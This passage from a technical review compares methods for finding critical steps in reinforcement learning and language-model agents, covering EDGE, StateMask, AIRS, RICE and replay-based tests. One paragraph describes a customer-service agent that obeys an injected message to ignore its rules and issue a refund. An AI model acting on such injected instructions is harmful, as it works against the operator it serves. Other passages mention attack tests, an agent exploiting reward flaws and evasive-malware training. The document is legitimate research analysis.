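where $R$ is the return from step $t$ onward, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with $n$ random actions starting at step $t$. The last column of the table gives $c(t,1)$. If the environment is deterministic, one run of the original policy is enough for the first term. Otherwise they recommend averaging over as many runs as for the random actions.

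To save time, they stop each run after $h$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, they estimate the resulting error as $\gamma^h$, so 299 steps suffice for an error below 5% when $\gamma = 0.99$. This estimate assumes that rewards are spread evenly over time. If the only reward comes 500 steps later, a 299-step run ends before reaching it, so every action seems unimportant.

A slightly different control repeats the recorded action and then lets the agent continue. In the toy episode, this gives average returns of 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1 for the five steps, and subtracting the results of the random actions leaves 0, 0.6, 0, 0.75 and 0. These differences measure how much the agent's actual choice helped. The control run in the table instead measures how much worse random behavior is than the agent's usual behavior, which is more useful for deciding when the agent needs supervision.

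### Attacks, repairs and missed steps

Guo and colleagues also test the explanations by attacking the agent. They explain 2,000 won episodes, find the 30 step numbers that are most often critical, and force the agent to act at random at those steps in new games. They then measure the change in its win rate over 500 games, using its normal win rate as the control. But the test favors global explanations. If the decisive moment is at step 40 in one episode and step 90 in another, a local method can find it both times and still produce a useless common list.

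In another test, they try to repair the agent. They replay each lost episode ten times with random actions at its five most critical consecutive steps. Whenever a replay ends in a win, they store the states and random actions in a table, and the repaired agent follows the table when it reaches those states again. They then measure the change in the win rate.

The lack of a control is a problem here too. Suppose the toy agent lost because it never got the key, and a bad explanation blames the walking at step 1. Each replay from step 1 has a 40% chance of ending in a win by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten replays wins is 99.4%. The table would then list a meaningless action as a repair. *CausalFlow* (2026), which looks for repairs in failed runs of language model agents, describes a partial safeguard. The method replaces one step, re-executes everything after it, and keeps only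 small repairs that succeed again on re-execution.

Grushin and colleagues point out that tests like EDGE's penalize high scores for unimportant steps (false positives) but tend not to penalize low scores for important ones (false negatives). In the toy task, a method that chooses only the door does well in the fidelity test even though it misses the key.

To find missed steps, one can replace the actions at the steps with low scores and check that the return stays the same. Cheng and colleagues do this for StateMask by measuring

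$$\frac{|\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta(\pi)|}{|\eta(\bar\pi)|},$$

where $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is the original agent's average return and $\eta(\pi)$ is its average return with random actions at the steps StateMask considers unimportant. A method can get a perfect 0 by calling every step important, so this number means little without the share of steps that were random. Grushin and colleagues' approach is more thorough, since it estimates the true criticality of steps whatever score a method gave them and then compares the two.

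### Resampling the agent's own actions

A random action may be one that the agent would never take. An alternative is to draw new actions from the agent's own policy and see how much the outcome varies. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, did this with a language model that answers questions by searching the web. They define the criticality of a state as

$$C(s_t) = \mathrm{std}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\bigl[R(\tau_{s_t, a'})\bigr],$$

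the standard deviation of the reward when the model draws a new action $a'$ at that state and afterwards always writes the most probable next token. Removing chance from the later steps means that all the variation comes from the one action.

One study resampled actions at 294 states from 70 tasks. At more than half of the states, the choice of action had almost no effect on the outcome. At around 10%, the standard deviation of the reward across the sampled actions was above 0.4. If the reward is either 0 or 1, this means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions led to success, so the choice of action at these states strongly affected whether the task succeeded.

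Resampling takes a lot of compute, so CARL uses the entropy of the model's actions, a measure of how undecided the model is, to find critical states during training. Shen and colleagues support this by showing that critical states had higher entropy. Part of that relationship comes from how they define criticality, because a model that always takes the same action has zero entropy and zero measured criticality, even if any other action would be disastrous.

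*What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) addresses this problem in programming agents. The method samples actions repeatedly and compares the outcomes of the different ones. If sampling keeps producing the same action, the method substitutes a similar one that the agent could plausibly have taken, so that there is something to compare. The toy agent shows why the substitution is necessary. The key step has a criticality of 0.5 when the agent has a 50% chance of getting the key, but only 0.1 when the chance is 99%, even though the agent needs the key just as much.

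The most probable actions do not always represent what an agent would do, and some environments are random themselves. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Critical-State RL*, therefore leave the later steps random and separate their influence statistically. They sample several actions at the same point and several continuations after each action. If $Q(a)$ is the average reward after action $a$, the total variance splits into

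$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_a\bigl[Q(a)\bigr] + \mathrm{E}_a\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)\bigr].$$

The first part comes from the choice of action, and the second from everything that follows. The next table compares this split with CARL's measure in the toy episode.

| Step | CARL's criticality | Variance from this action | Variance from later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (walks) | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
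| 2 (key) | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 3 (walks) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 4 (door) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 (episode ends) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 has the same total variance as the key step, 0.24, although the action there has no effect. All the measures find the key and the door, but CARL's measure ranks the key first, the variance split ranks them equally, and random replacement with a control ranks the door first. Anyone publishing such a ranking needs to state which alternative actions they used and what happened after them.

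The number of continuations also matters. With four per action at step 1, chance alone would give the actions' averages a variance of 0.06. Chen and colleagues subtract an estimate of this variance.

This work began after a puzzling result with Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. In one kind of task, the user asks for something before the necessary tool is available, and the model should wait and use the tool once it is. In one group of attempts, the model correctly declined to act every time, but the rewards still varied between 0 and 1 because they depended on a later turn. A method that looked only for mixed rewards would have wrongly selected the turn where the model declined.

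Chen and colleagues checked their selections by training the model on one turn at a time. Each task initially lacked either a tool or a piece of information.

| What is missing | Turn trained | Variance from the action | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | after it arrives (selected) | 0.0267 | 14.0% | 28.3% |
| Tool | before it arrives | 0.0103 | 14.0% | 9.5% |
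| Information | before it arrives (selected) | 0.0361 | 43.5% | 47.3% |
| Information | after it arrives | 0.0000 | 43.5% | 44.5% |

Training helped more at the selected turn in both tasks. However, random guessing would pick the better turn in both tasks one time in four, and the unselected turns had only one training run each, compared with four for the selected turns. The large gain in the first task is good evidence that the selected turn mattered. The evidence from the second task is much weaker, with a gain of 3.8 points at the selected turn and 1 point at the other.

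### How reliable a replay is

Even with a control, a few replays give a noisy estimate. In the toy episode, the control run at the key step succeeds 40% of the time and the random action succeeds 20% of the time. With 16 replays of each, the estimated difference of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.16, so it could easily be due to chance. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 160 replays of each.

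Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured this problem in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter language model as the agent. Zhang took four turns from each of 43 episodes, 172 in total. From each turn, the agent continued the episode 16 times after its recorded action and 16 times after each of four alternative actions. Zhang defined a turn's effect as the success rate after the recorded action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated everything with new random seeds, for 27,520 continuations in total.

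The two sets of effects had a Pearson correlation of 0.736 but a Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings, of 0.330. A few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when the order of the many small ones is mostly noise. The median Spearman correlation within single episodes was higher, at 0.6, though 14 of the 43 episodes had too many ties to compute one. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

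So replays can identify a few decisive steps, but a complete ranking from 16 replays per action is unreliable. A method that ranks the less important steps differently may still be right.

Zhang also tested whether step scores help rescue failed episodes. Zhang used one score to find the turn where the agent was least confident, and another to find the turn whose action had the lowest likelihood score once the outcome was known. At that turn, Zhang replaced the action with the alternative that had worked best in the first set of replays, and measured success in the second set. With either score, the success rate in the 30 failed episodes was 8.54 percentage points higher than when the agent repeated its original action.

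Zhang calls this rerun of the original action "an essential comparator", because an action that failed once may succeed the next time. The improvement still does not prove that the scores identify good turns, because the best alternative did almost as well at randomly chosen turns. Choosing turns by score gave an advantage of 3.33 points over random choice, with an interval from −2.08 to 13.33, so the true advantage could be zero. A test of step scores therefore needs two comparisons, one with the agent's own action at the same step and one with random steps.

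Another way to check scores is to use a simple task where one can calculate the right answer without replays. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a one-dimensional game in which the agent moves left to get a key and then right to a door. The exact advantage of each action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, is known in every position. The method has a language model comment on the finished episode, and estimates the advantage from how the comments change the agent's action probabilities. It needed about a hundredth as many samples as averaging returns. As with Corcoll and colleagues' method, this efficiency may not carry over to games with unfamiliar rules.

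### Limits of replaying

Every test on the agent requires returning to a chosen point in the episode. Grushin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. If the simulator can save its state, the tester loads that state before every trial. If it can't save its state but is deterministic, the tester restarts the episode and repeats all the earlier actions. If neither is possible, their method cannot estimate criticality. Cheng and colleagues note that random actions may be unacceptable in safety-critical settings and propose building a simulator for those settings. The results then depend on how well the simulator matches reality.

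Replaying also takes far more computation than explaining a predictor. Doing 16 random trials and 16 control runs for every step of a 200-step episode requires 6,400 partial games. Someone with enough computation for that doesn't need a return predictor for this episode. The predictor is useful when there are many episodes to explain, and replaying a small sample of them can show whether to trust it.

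Random actions can be unrealistic even in a simulator. The runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass controls its body with 17 numbers, and ten steps of random actions might make it fall at almost any point. The test would then mostly measure how easily the runner loses its balance rather than how much its decisions matter. Actions drawn from the agent's own policy, or plausible alternatives like Zhang's, avoid this problem.

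The hardest problem is that steps can cancel each other's effects on the return. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss cases where a helpful state and a harmful one do this. In the fidelity test, random actions may remove both a mistake and the recovery from it, leaving the return unchanged.

An agent can also compensate for a replaced step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and thanks the customer. The cause is the decision, not the step that issues the refund. But if someone blocks only that step, the result depends on whether the agent can try again. If it can, it may still issue the refund, and the step then seems unimportant. If it can't, blocking the step prevents the refund, and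 the step seems as important as the decision.

Replacing one step at a time fails when two steps do the same job, as with the two identical keys discussed under RUDDER, because the other step still secures the return. According to the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values to detect such redundancy. A Shapley value is the average effect of removing a step over all the orders in which one could remove the steps. Removing one key has no effect, and then removing the other loses the whole return, so each key averages 0.5 over the two orders. The number of combinations to replay doubles with each added step, from four for two steps to more than a billion for 30, so for long episodes one can only replay a sample of them.

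## EDGE and StateMask, the methods proposed instead

A return predictor can credit the wrong step, and replaying the game at every step takes too much computation to do for every episode. In EDGE, Guo and colleagues kept the return predictor but redesigned its last part so they could read the step scores directly from it. StateMask, a later method, has no return predictor and plays the game to learn which of the agent's actions matter.

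### How EDGE turns an episode into step scores

Like the baselines, EDGE begins with a recurrent network that produces a memory vector $h_t$ at each step. A small network then turns the last memory vector, $h_T$, into a second vector, $e$, which describes the whole episode.

The next part is a Gaussian process, a way to learn an unknown function without choosing a formula for it in advance. It assumes that the function's values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between each pair of values, so similar inputs tend to have similar values. EDGE uses the kernel

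$$k(x, x') = \exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x - x')^\top \Theta\,(x - x')\bigr),$$

where $\Theta$ controls how fast similarity fades with distance. If the inputs are single numbers and $\Theta = 1$, two inputs 0.5 apart have a covariance of 0.88, and two inputs 3 apart have a covariance of 0.01.

EDGE applies one kernel to the step vectors $h_t$ and another to the episode vectors $e$, and adds the results. In the notation of Guo and colleagues, slightly simplified, the model for a numerical return is

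$$f \mid X \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(0,\ \alpha_s^2 K_s + \alpha_e^2 K_e\bigr), \qquad y_i \mid F_i \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(F_i w^\top,\ \sigma^2\bigr).$$

$K_s$ contains the similarities between all pairs of steps, $K_e$ contains the similarities between the episodes they belong to, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_e$ set the balance between the two. $F_i$ lists the values of $f$ at the $T$ steps of episode $i$. The predicted return is the weighted sum $w_1 F_{i,1} + \dots + w_T F_{i,T}$, and the weights are the step scores. When the return is a win or a loss, EDGE uses a separate set of weights for each outcome and turns the two sums into probabilities with a softmax.

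The data are too large for an exact calculation. Pong's 21,500 training episodes of 200 steps give 4.3 million values of $f$, and their covariance matrix would have about 18 trillion entries. EDGE therefore learns a few reference inputs, called inducing points, estimates $f$ at those points, and uses the covariances to estimate its other values. Guo and colleagues used 100 inducing points in Pong and 600 in the MuJoCo games, so the largest matrix they had to invert had 600 rows.

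EDGE also adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_t |w_t|$, which pushes small weights to zero and leaves a shorter list of important steps. It trains all parts of the model together by maximizing a lower bound on the probability of the recorded returns.

### Do the weights have to reflect the prediction?

The case for EDGE rests on two objections to the baselines. The first, discussed under attention, is that a separate predictor can undo the weights, so EDGE puts the weights in the last layer. The second is that the baselines treat each episode separately, although one agent's episodes resemble each other, so EDGE builds that resemblance into the covariance.

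The model equation reveals a problem with the first argument. The episode part of $f$ depends only on $e$, so it has the same value at every step of an episode. If $f_s$ is the step part and $f_e$ the episode part, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \alpha_s \sum_t w_t\, f_s(h_t) + \alpha_e\, f_e(e) \sum_t w_t.$$

The second term depends only on the sum of the weights. In the key-and-door example, $e$ can record whether the door opened, so this term can predict every return by itself. Weights of 1 on the first walking step, 0.5 each on the key and the door, or 0.2 on every step would then give identical predictions. The sparsity penalty would also be the same, because the absolute weights add up to 1 in each case. Refitting the model without the episode part would show how much the scores depend on it.

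A similar ambiguity arises when EDGE predicts a win or a loss, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two sets of weights. Suppose the difference is 1 at both the key and the door. The weights for a win could be 1 at the key and 0 at the door, and those for a loss 0 and −1, so that the key explains wins and the door explains losses. Swapping the two steps gives the same predictions and the same penalty but the opposite explanation. Ranking steps by the difference avoids this problem.

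The evidence for the second argument is indirect. Guo and colleagues take EDGE's high test accuracy as confirmation that the Gaussian process helps. But EDGE only matches the attention network in Pong, and its clearest advantage over all the other classifiers is less than one percentage point, in Kick-And-Defend. An ordinary network also tends to give similar episodes similar predictions, because it processes them all with the same weights. EDGE differs from the baselines in several ways, so a fair test of this argument would remove only the episode kernel.

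### When step 57 is the same in every episode

With constant weights, step 57 has the same score in every episode, or one score in all wins and another in all losses. This makes sense when events happen at similar times across episodes. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, for example, the two robots start facing each other, so the runner probably reaches the blocker at about the same step in most episodes. Constant weights make less sense in Kick-And-Defend, where the kicker, the goalkeeper and the ball start in random places.

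Suppose the toy agent wanders for 0 to 9 extra steps before it reaches the key, with each delay equally likely. The key can then come at any step from 2 to 11, so any fixed position matches it in at most 10% of episodes.

Where the padding goes also affects what a position means. If the blanks come at the end, position 57 is the 57th step of the game. If they come at the start, in an episode padded to 200 steps, position 57 is 143 steps before the end. Padding at the start suits games decided by the last few moves.

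Guo and colleagues suggest adapting the global scores to a single episode by adding the steps most similar to the globally important ones. But if the key comes late in that episode, the search may start from a walking step and find only more walking steps.

Guo and colleagues also built a version in which a small network computes the weights for each episode. For each step, the network adds up the numbers in the step's vector and the episode vector, then turns the resulting $T$ numbers into weights. An extra penalty keeps the weights nearly constant when the input changes slightly. This version handles only wins and losses, because the calculation for numerical returns becomes much harder. Its accuracy in Kick-And-Defend was 98.9%, compared with 99.7% for constant weights, and they suspect overfitting.

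Weights that vary between episodes also weaken the original argument for the last layer. If $f$ were 1 at every step, the small network could still predict a win by giving some step a large weight in won episodes. The choice of step would be arbitrary, as when a rationale net encodes the answer in its selection.

Guo and colleagues mention other limits of EDGE. It gives a single best estimate of each weight without measuring its uncertainty, and it may need a larger model for games with many players. It does not cover chess or Go because the players take turns.

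### AIRS and the scores of a single episode

In 2023, Yu, Guo and colleagues, in *AIRS*, criticized EDGE's scores as too general for finding out why one particular run failed. Their method also learns from recorded episodes. A recurrent network turns the states into vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and the predicted return is

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta(x_t)\, g(x_t),$$

where $\theta$ and $g$ are small networks. The score of step $t$ is the size of $\theta(x_t)$. A penalty makes the model behave almost like a linear one around each episode, so that similar episodes get similar scores.

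However, a step's contribution to the prediction is the product of $\theta$ and $g$. A weight of 0.1 with $g = 5$ contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 with $g = 1$, but AIRS would score the second step five times as high. The vectors also come from a recurrent network, so a late step can again contain information about an early one.

AIRS removes steps whose states correlate only weakly with the return across episodes. In the toy task, the correlation with the return is 0.82 for holding the key and 1 for an open door. The filter would remove step 1, but it could keep steps 3 and 5, because the key is still visible at step 3 and the open door is still visible at step 5.

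Yu and colleagues tested AIRS by replacing the actions at its chosen steps with random ones and measuring the change in return. They divided this by the change from doing the same at randomly chosen steps, so a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. AIRS had the highest ratio in every task when they replaced the actions at one step or over a short stretch. When they replaced six steps in a cryptocurrency-mining task or 30% of the steps in a driving task, the ratios for all the methods fell below 1. Yu and colleagues suggest that a long stretch of random actions ends these tasks early wherever it occurs.

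The most convincing use of AIRS was in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator of attacks on computer networks. In one failed episode, the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. Yu and colleagues replaced its action at the step AIRS ranked highest, and the agent went on to take over the whole network. This led them to two mistakes in the reward design. Actions carried no time penalty, and attacks between machines the agent already controlled could earn rewards. After they fixed both and retrained the agent, its success rate rose from 89.3% to 99.7% on one type of network and from 80.5% to 92.5% on another. Microsoft acknowledged the findings.

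A high score does not mean that the agent made a mistake. In the mining task, Yu and colleagues replaced the agent's action in each of the five states that AIRS selected most often. The average reward rose for two of the states and fell for the other three.

### StateMask and the actions that don't matter

Cheng and colleagues start from the opposite question of how many of an agent's actions they can replace with random ones without changing its average result. StateMask keeps the agent fixed and trains a second policy, the mask network, which takes the current state as input and either lets the agent act or substitutes a random action. A state's importance is the probability that the mask network lets the agent act there.

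Let $\eta(\bar\pi)$ be the original agent's expected return and $\eta(\pi)$ its expected return with the mask in place. If $m_t$ is 1 when the mask network replaces the action and 0 otherwise, the problem is

$$\min\, |\eta(\pi) - \eta(\bar\pi)| \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathrm{E}[m_t] \ge c.$$

The constraint requires the mask network to replace at least a share $c$ of the actions, because otherwise it could get a perfect result by replacing nothing.

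Suppose a replaced action in the toy task gets the key, or opens the door, with probability 0.25. Replacing the actions at steps 1, 3 and 5 leaves the expected return at 0.4. Replacing the key action lowers it to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and replacing the door action lowers it to 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The mask network should therefore not replace the key or door action.

StateMask takes the state as input, so it can also learn that the action at the door doesn't matter when the agent has no key. In an episode lost that way, it would correctly mark only step 2 as important. A plain gradient identifies no important step in the same episode. StateMask also gives no credit to the open door at step 5, because no action at that step can change the return, so it avoids explaining away.

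StateMask also has an advantage over replacing one step at a time when the agent picks up two identical keys and needs only one. Replacing either pickup alone doesn't change the return, so the one-at-a-time method misses both. StateMask's mask network can't replace both pickups without lowering the return, so it has to leave at least one in place.

Training the mask network is itself a reinforcement learning problem. StateMask raises the masked agent's return $\eta(\pi)$ but caps it at $2\eta(\bar\pi) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}})$, where $\eta(\bar\pi)$ is the target and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the masked agent before the update. It does this because simply raising the return when it is too low and lowering it when it is too high could make it oscillate around the target. If the target is 0.4 and the current return is 0.3, the new return has to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, so the gap cannot grow. In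 practice, the algorithm only approximates this guarantee.

The masked agents' average return differed from the original agents' by 5.17% on average across ten games. The largest difference was 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu.

The implementation uses a bonus for replacing actions instead of the constraint, and the bonus is zero in five of the ten games. With no bonus, the objective doesn't reward the mask network for replacing an unimportant action, so the toy agent's walking steps could get any score. Cheng and colleagues varied the bonus in Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass and found that a larger bonus increased the share of replaced actions but changed the fidelity scores little.

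A more basic problem is that good and bad steps can cancel out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this for states in the same episode, but it can also happen across episodes, because the objective compares averages over all of them. Suppose the agent acts badly in state A in some episodes and well in state B in others. If a random action would raise the expected return by 0.1 in A and lower it by 0.1 in B, replacing both actions can leave the average unchanged, so both states may seem unimportant.

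### Recordings or a simulator

None of these methods needs the agent's policy or value network, but they need different kinds of access.

| Method | To train | To score a new episode |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE, constant weights | recorded states, actions and returns | nothing more |
| AIRS | recorded states and returns | the episode's states |
| StateMask | the agent's actions on request and a running environment | the episode's states |

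StateMask needs the agent and a simulator, so it cannot be used with recordings alone. It learns from what happens after a changed action, which is an advantage over EDGE and AIRS, which learn only how recorded events correlate with returns. However, it can need a lot of training, from 20,000 steps in Pong to 80 million in StarCraft II.

Cheng and colleagues, three of whom had worked on EDGE, write that its statistical model is ineffective for agents with long episodes and that EDGE has to build a separate model for every new episode. The second claim doesn't fit the version of EDGE with constant weights, and they describe EDGE in their own supplement as a global method with a negligible explanation time.

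### RICE and training from the important states

Training can stall once an agent has learned a fairly good strategy that small changes only make worse. Cheng and colleagues' *RICE* resumes training such an agent, starting some rounds from important states and the rest from the beginning. To find an important state, RICE runs the agent, picks the state that mattered most in the episode, and resets the simulator to it. The agent also gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which RICE detects by how badly one network predicts the output of a second, fixed network.

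RICE finds the important states with a simpler version of StateMask, which maximizes the masked agent's return plus a bonus $\alpha$ for every replaced action. In the toy task, the mask network keeps the agent's actions at both the key and the door if $\alpha$ is below 0.16. Between 0.16 and 0.55 it keeps only the action at the door, and above 0.55 it keeps none. The simpler version took 16.8% less time to train on average than the original and had comparable fidelity.

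The simplification assumes that a random action is never better, on average, than following the agent's policy. This assumption fails in the states where the agent makes its worst mistakes. The mask network would replace the agent's action there, since doing so raises the return, and the state would count as unimportant. In the StateMask experiments, maximizing the return directly had already given less faithful explanations for agents that weren't fully trained, which are the agents RICE is for.

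The next table shows the average final reward, where higher is better, in four robot simulations and four applications. "Important states only" is the retraining method from StateMask, and "RICE, random states" uses randomly chosen states instead of the important ones.

| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Important states only | RICE, random states | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
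| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Network defense | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware that evades detection | 42.20 | 49.33 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

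RICE did best in all eight tasks, but in the robot simulations random states gave 86% to 94% of its gain. The choice of states mattered much more in the applications, where random states gave 21% of the gain in driving, 33% in mining and 42% in the malware task, and made the network defender worse. The malware result is less certain, because the difference of 8.9 points is about as large as the standard deviations.

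Starting every round from an important state made the agent worse at driving and network defense, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Starting a quarter or half of the rounds from one worked best.

RICE needs a simulator that can return to a chosen state, and an agent that already visits most of the states a good strategy would reach. It can also waste training on an important state where the agent already takes the best action.

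Shen and colleagues apply a similar idea in CARL, which focuses a language model's training on the actions taken in critical states instead of giving every part of an attempt the same credit.

### Importance across several agents

In a team game, an explanation also has to identify which player mattered at a given moment. StateMask can explain one agent at a time by treating its teammates as part of the environment, but this can fail when teammates can do each other's jobs. If either of two agents can open a door, a random action by one makes little difference, so two separately trained masks may mark both agents as unimportant.

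*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMAI, which gives each agent its own mask and trains the masks together. It tries to replace as many actions as possible while keeping the team's expected return unchanged. During training, another network combines the values of the individual masking decisions into a value for the whole team. In the door example, the masks would learn to replace one agent's action but not both. EMAI produces a score for each agent at each time step.

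Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks from StarCraft battles, simulated football and a navigation game. At every step, they replaced the action of the agent with the highest score. They then calculated the ratio of the change in return to the change when the agent was chosen at random. EMAI's ratio was 11% to 118% higher than those of the other methods, which included StateMask. In a battle of 27 units against 30, the other methods were close to random choice or worse.

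In one recorded football attack, EMAI picked the player running with the ball, then the teammate who received it and passed it on, and finally the scorer. In the large battle, it picked the units on the flanks, which spread out to surround the enemy. All the units were of the same type, so the role of the flanking units was harder to see by looking at which units hit each other. Chen and colleagues note that EMAI measures only the effect of an agent's actions, though an agent could also matter because of what it sees or plans.

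## What the published comparisons show

Guo and colleagues ran the only known experiment that compares RUDDER, saliency, attention and the rationale net on the same agents. They measured a fidelity score and tested three uses of the step scores: attacking an agent, repairing it, and defending it against a hostile opponent. Each of these tests measured the change in win rate, which is easier to interpret than the fidelity score.

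### Attack, repair and defense

In the attack, the agent takes random actions at the 30 step numbers that a method most often ranks as critical in won episodes. In the repair, also called patching, the agent follows a table of random actions that had turned lost episodes into wins during replays.

The defense uses only You-Shall-Not-Pass, where the runner faces an adversarial blocker that drops to the ground on purpose to trick the runner into falling too. In an episode the runner lost, EDGE gave its highest scores to the steps where the blocker did this. In an episode the runner won, similar steps scored lower. Guo and colleagues guessed that the runner would do better if it could not see the blocker at those moments, so they hid the blocker at the steps that each method ranked as critical in lost episodes.

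The table gives the average change in win rate over three runs, in percentage points. A larger fall is better in the attack, and a larger rise is better in the other two tests.

| Test | Game | RUDDER | Saliency | Attention | Rationale net | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pong | −19.93 | −30.33 | −25.27 | −29.20 | −65.47 |
| Attack | You-Shall-Not-Pass | −32.53 | −29.33 | −33.93 | −30.00 | −35.13 |
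| Attack | Kick-And-Defend | −21.80 | −37.87 | −41.20 | −7.13 | −43.47 |
| Repair | Pong | +1.89 | −1.13 | −0.58 | −3.66 | +2.75 |
| Repair | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +1.76 | +0.92 | +0.44 | +1.68 | +2.91 |
| Repair | Kick-And-Defend | +0.96 | +1.17 | +0.57 | +1.21 | +1.21 |
| Defense | You-Shall-Not-Pass | +8.54 | +12.69 | +25.10 | +25.42 | +35.30 |

EDGE has the best result in every row, although it ties with the rationale net in the Kick-And-Defend repair. It beats the best baseline by 35 points in the Pong attack but by only 1.2 points in the You-Shall-Not-Pass attack.

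The defense was not compared with hiding the blocker at 30 random steps or throughout the game, either of which might also help a runner that falls because of what it sees. Without those comparisons, it is unclear how much of the 35-point gain comes from choosing the right steps.

### No baseline wins throughout

Here are the four baselines in order for each test:

| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
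|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, Pong | Saliency | Rationale net | Attention | RUDDER |
| Attack, You-Shall-Not-Pass | Attention | RUDDER | Rationale net | Saliency |
| Attack, Kick-And-Defend | Attention | Saliency | RUDDER | Rationale net |
| Repair, Pong | RUDDER | Attention | Saliency | Rationale net |
| Repair, You-Shall-Not-Pass | RUDDER | Rationale net | Saliency | Attention |
| Repair, Kick-And-Defend | Rationale net | Saliency | RUDDER | Attention |
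| Defense, You-Shall-Not-Pass | Rationale net | Attention | Saliency | RUDDER |

Every baseline ranks first at least once and last at least once. The average rank is 2.4 each for attention and the rationale net, and 2.6 each for RUDDER and saliency. Random ranking would give each method 2.5 on average.

RUDDER is the best baseline for repairing the Pong agent and the worst for attacking it. This may be because the repair uses the scores of each lost episode separately, while the attack merges the scores of many won episodes into one list and so loses decisive moments that come at different times in different games. In the MuJoCo games, attention is the best baseline in both attacks and the worst in both repairs.

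The rationale net almost fails the Kick-And-Defend attack, at 7.13 points, although its return predictor is the most accurate of the three baseline classifiers in that game, at 98.8%. This fits the earlier point that a rationale net can predict well from badly chosen steps.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how many steps the attacker changes. Guo and colleagues repeated the attack with 10 and 20 steps, and the best baseline changed in all three games. With 10 steps, it was the rationale net in Pong and RUDDER in both MuJoCo games. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, RUDDER also did slightly better than EDGE, scoring 9.73 points to EDGE's 9.60.

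### Three runs per number

Each number in the results table is an average of only three runs. Guo and colleagues compared EDGE with each baseline in a one-sided paired t-test. They subtracted the baseline's result from EDGE's in each run and tested only whether the average difference favored EDGE. With three pairs, the average difference has to be about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the differences to reach p = 0.05.

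Of the 28 comparisons, 18 have a p-value below 0.05:

| Test | Comparisons below 0.05 | Baselines that EDGE does not clearly beat |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, Pong | 4 of 4 | none |
| Attack, You-Shall-Not-Pass | 1 of 4 | RUDDER (0.19), saliency (0.13), attention (0.35) |
| Attack, Kick-And-Defend | 2 of 4 | saliency (0.08), attention (0.28) |
| Repair, Pong | 2 of 4 | RUDDER (0.29), attention (0.09) |
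| Repair, You-Shall-Not-Pass | 4 of 4 | none |
| Repair, Kick-And-Defend | 1 of 4 | RUDDER (0.12), saliency (0.43), rationale net (0.49) |
| Defense, You-Shall-Not-Pass | 4 of 4 | none |

Of the 28 comparisons, 18 have p-values below 0.05. If EDGE were no better than the baselines, about 1.4 would fall below 0.05 by chance, so this is good evidence that EDGE does better overall on these tests. The evidence for any single comparison is weaker. Only four pass the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0018, which is 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons.

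Most of the clear evidence from the attacks comes from Pong. Across the three numbers of steps, all 12 Pong comparisons have p-values below 0.05, compared with only 5 of the 24 MuJoCo comparisons (another five round to 0.05). The results do not show that EDGE finds better steps to attack than attention does in either MuJoCo game.

The published spreads between runs are hard to use because they are labeled as both standard errors and standard deviations in the caption of the results table, and with three runs the standard deviation is 1.7 times the standard error. It is also unclear whether the runs used newly trained models or only new games. If each method kept one trained model, the p-values don't account for variation from training, which matters because two equally accurate predictors can rely on different steps.

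### A test that suits EDGE

The attack needs one list of step numbers for all games, which gives EDGE's constant weights an advantage over the baselines' separate scores for each episode. Guo and colleagues had a version of EDGE that scores each episode separately, but they used the constant weights in all three practical tests. Testing that version in the attack would have shown how much of EDGE's lead comes from the model and how much from having fixed positions.

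Fixed positions cannot explain all of EDGE's lead. The fidelity test replays each episode using that episode's own scores, and Guo and colleagues report that EDGE also did best on it in all three games. This test is also flawed, especially in how it treats replays that leave the return unchanged.

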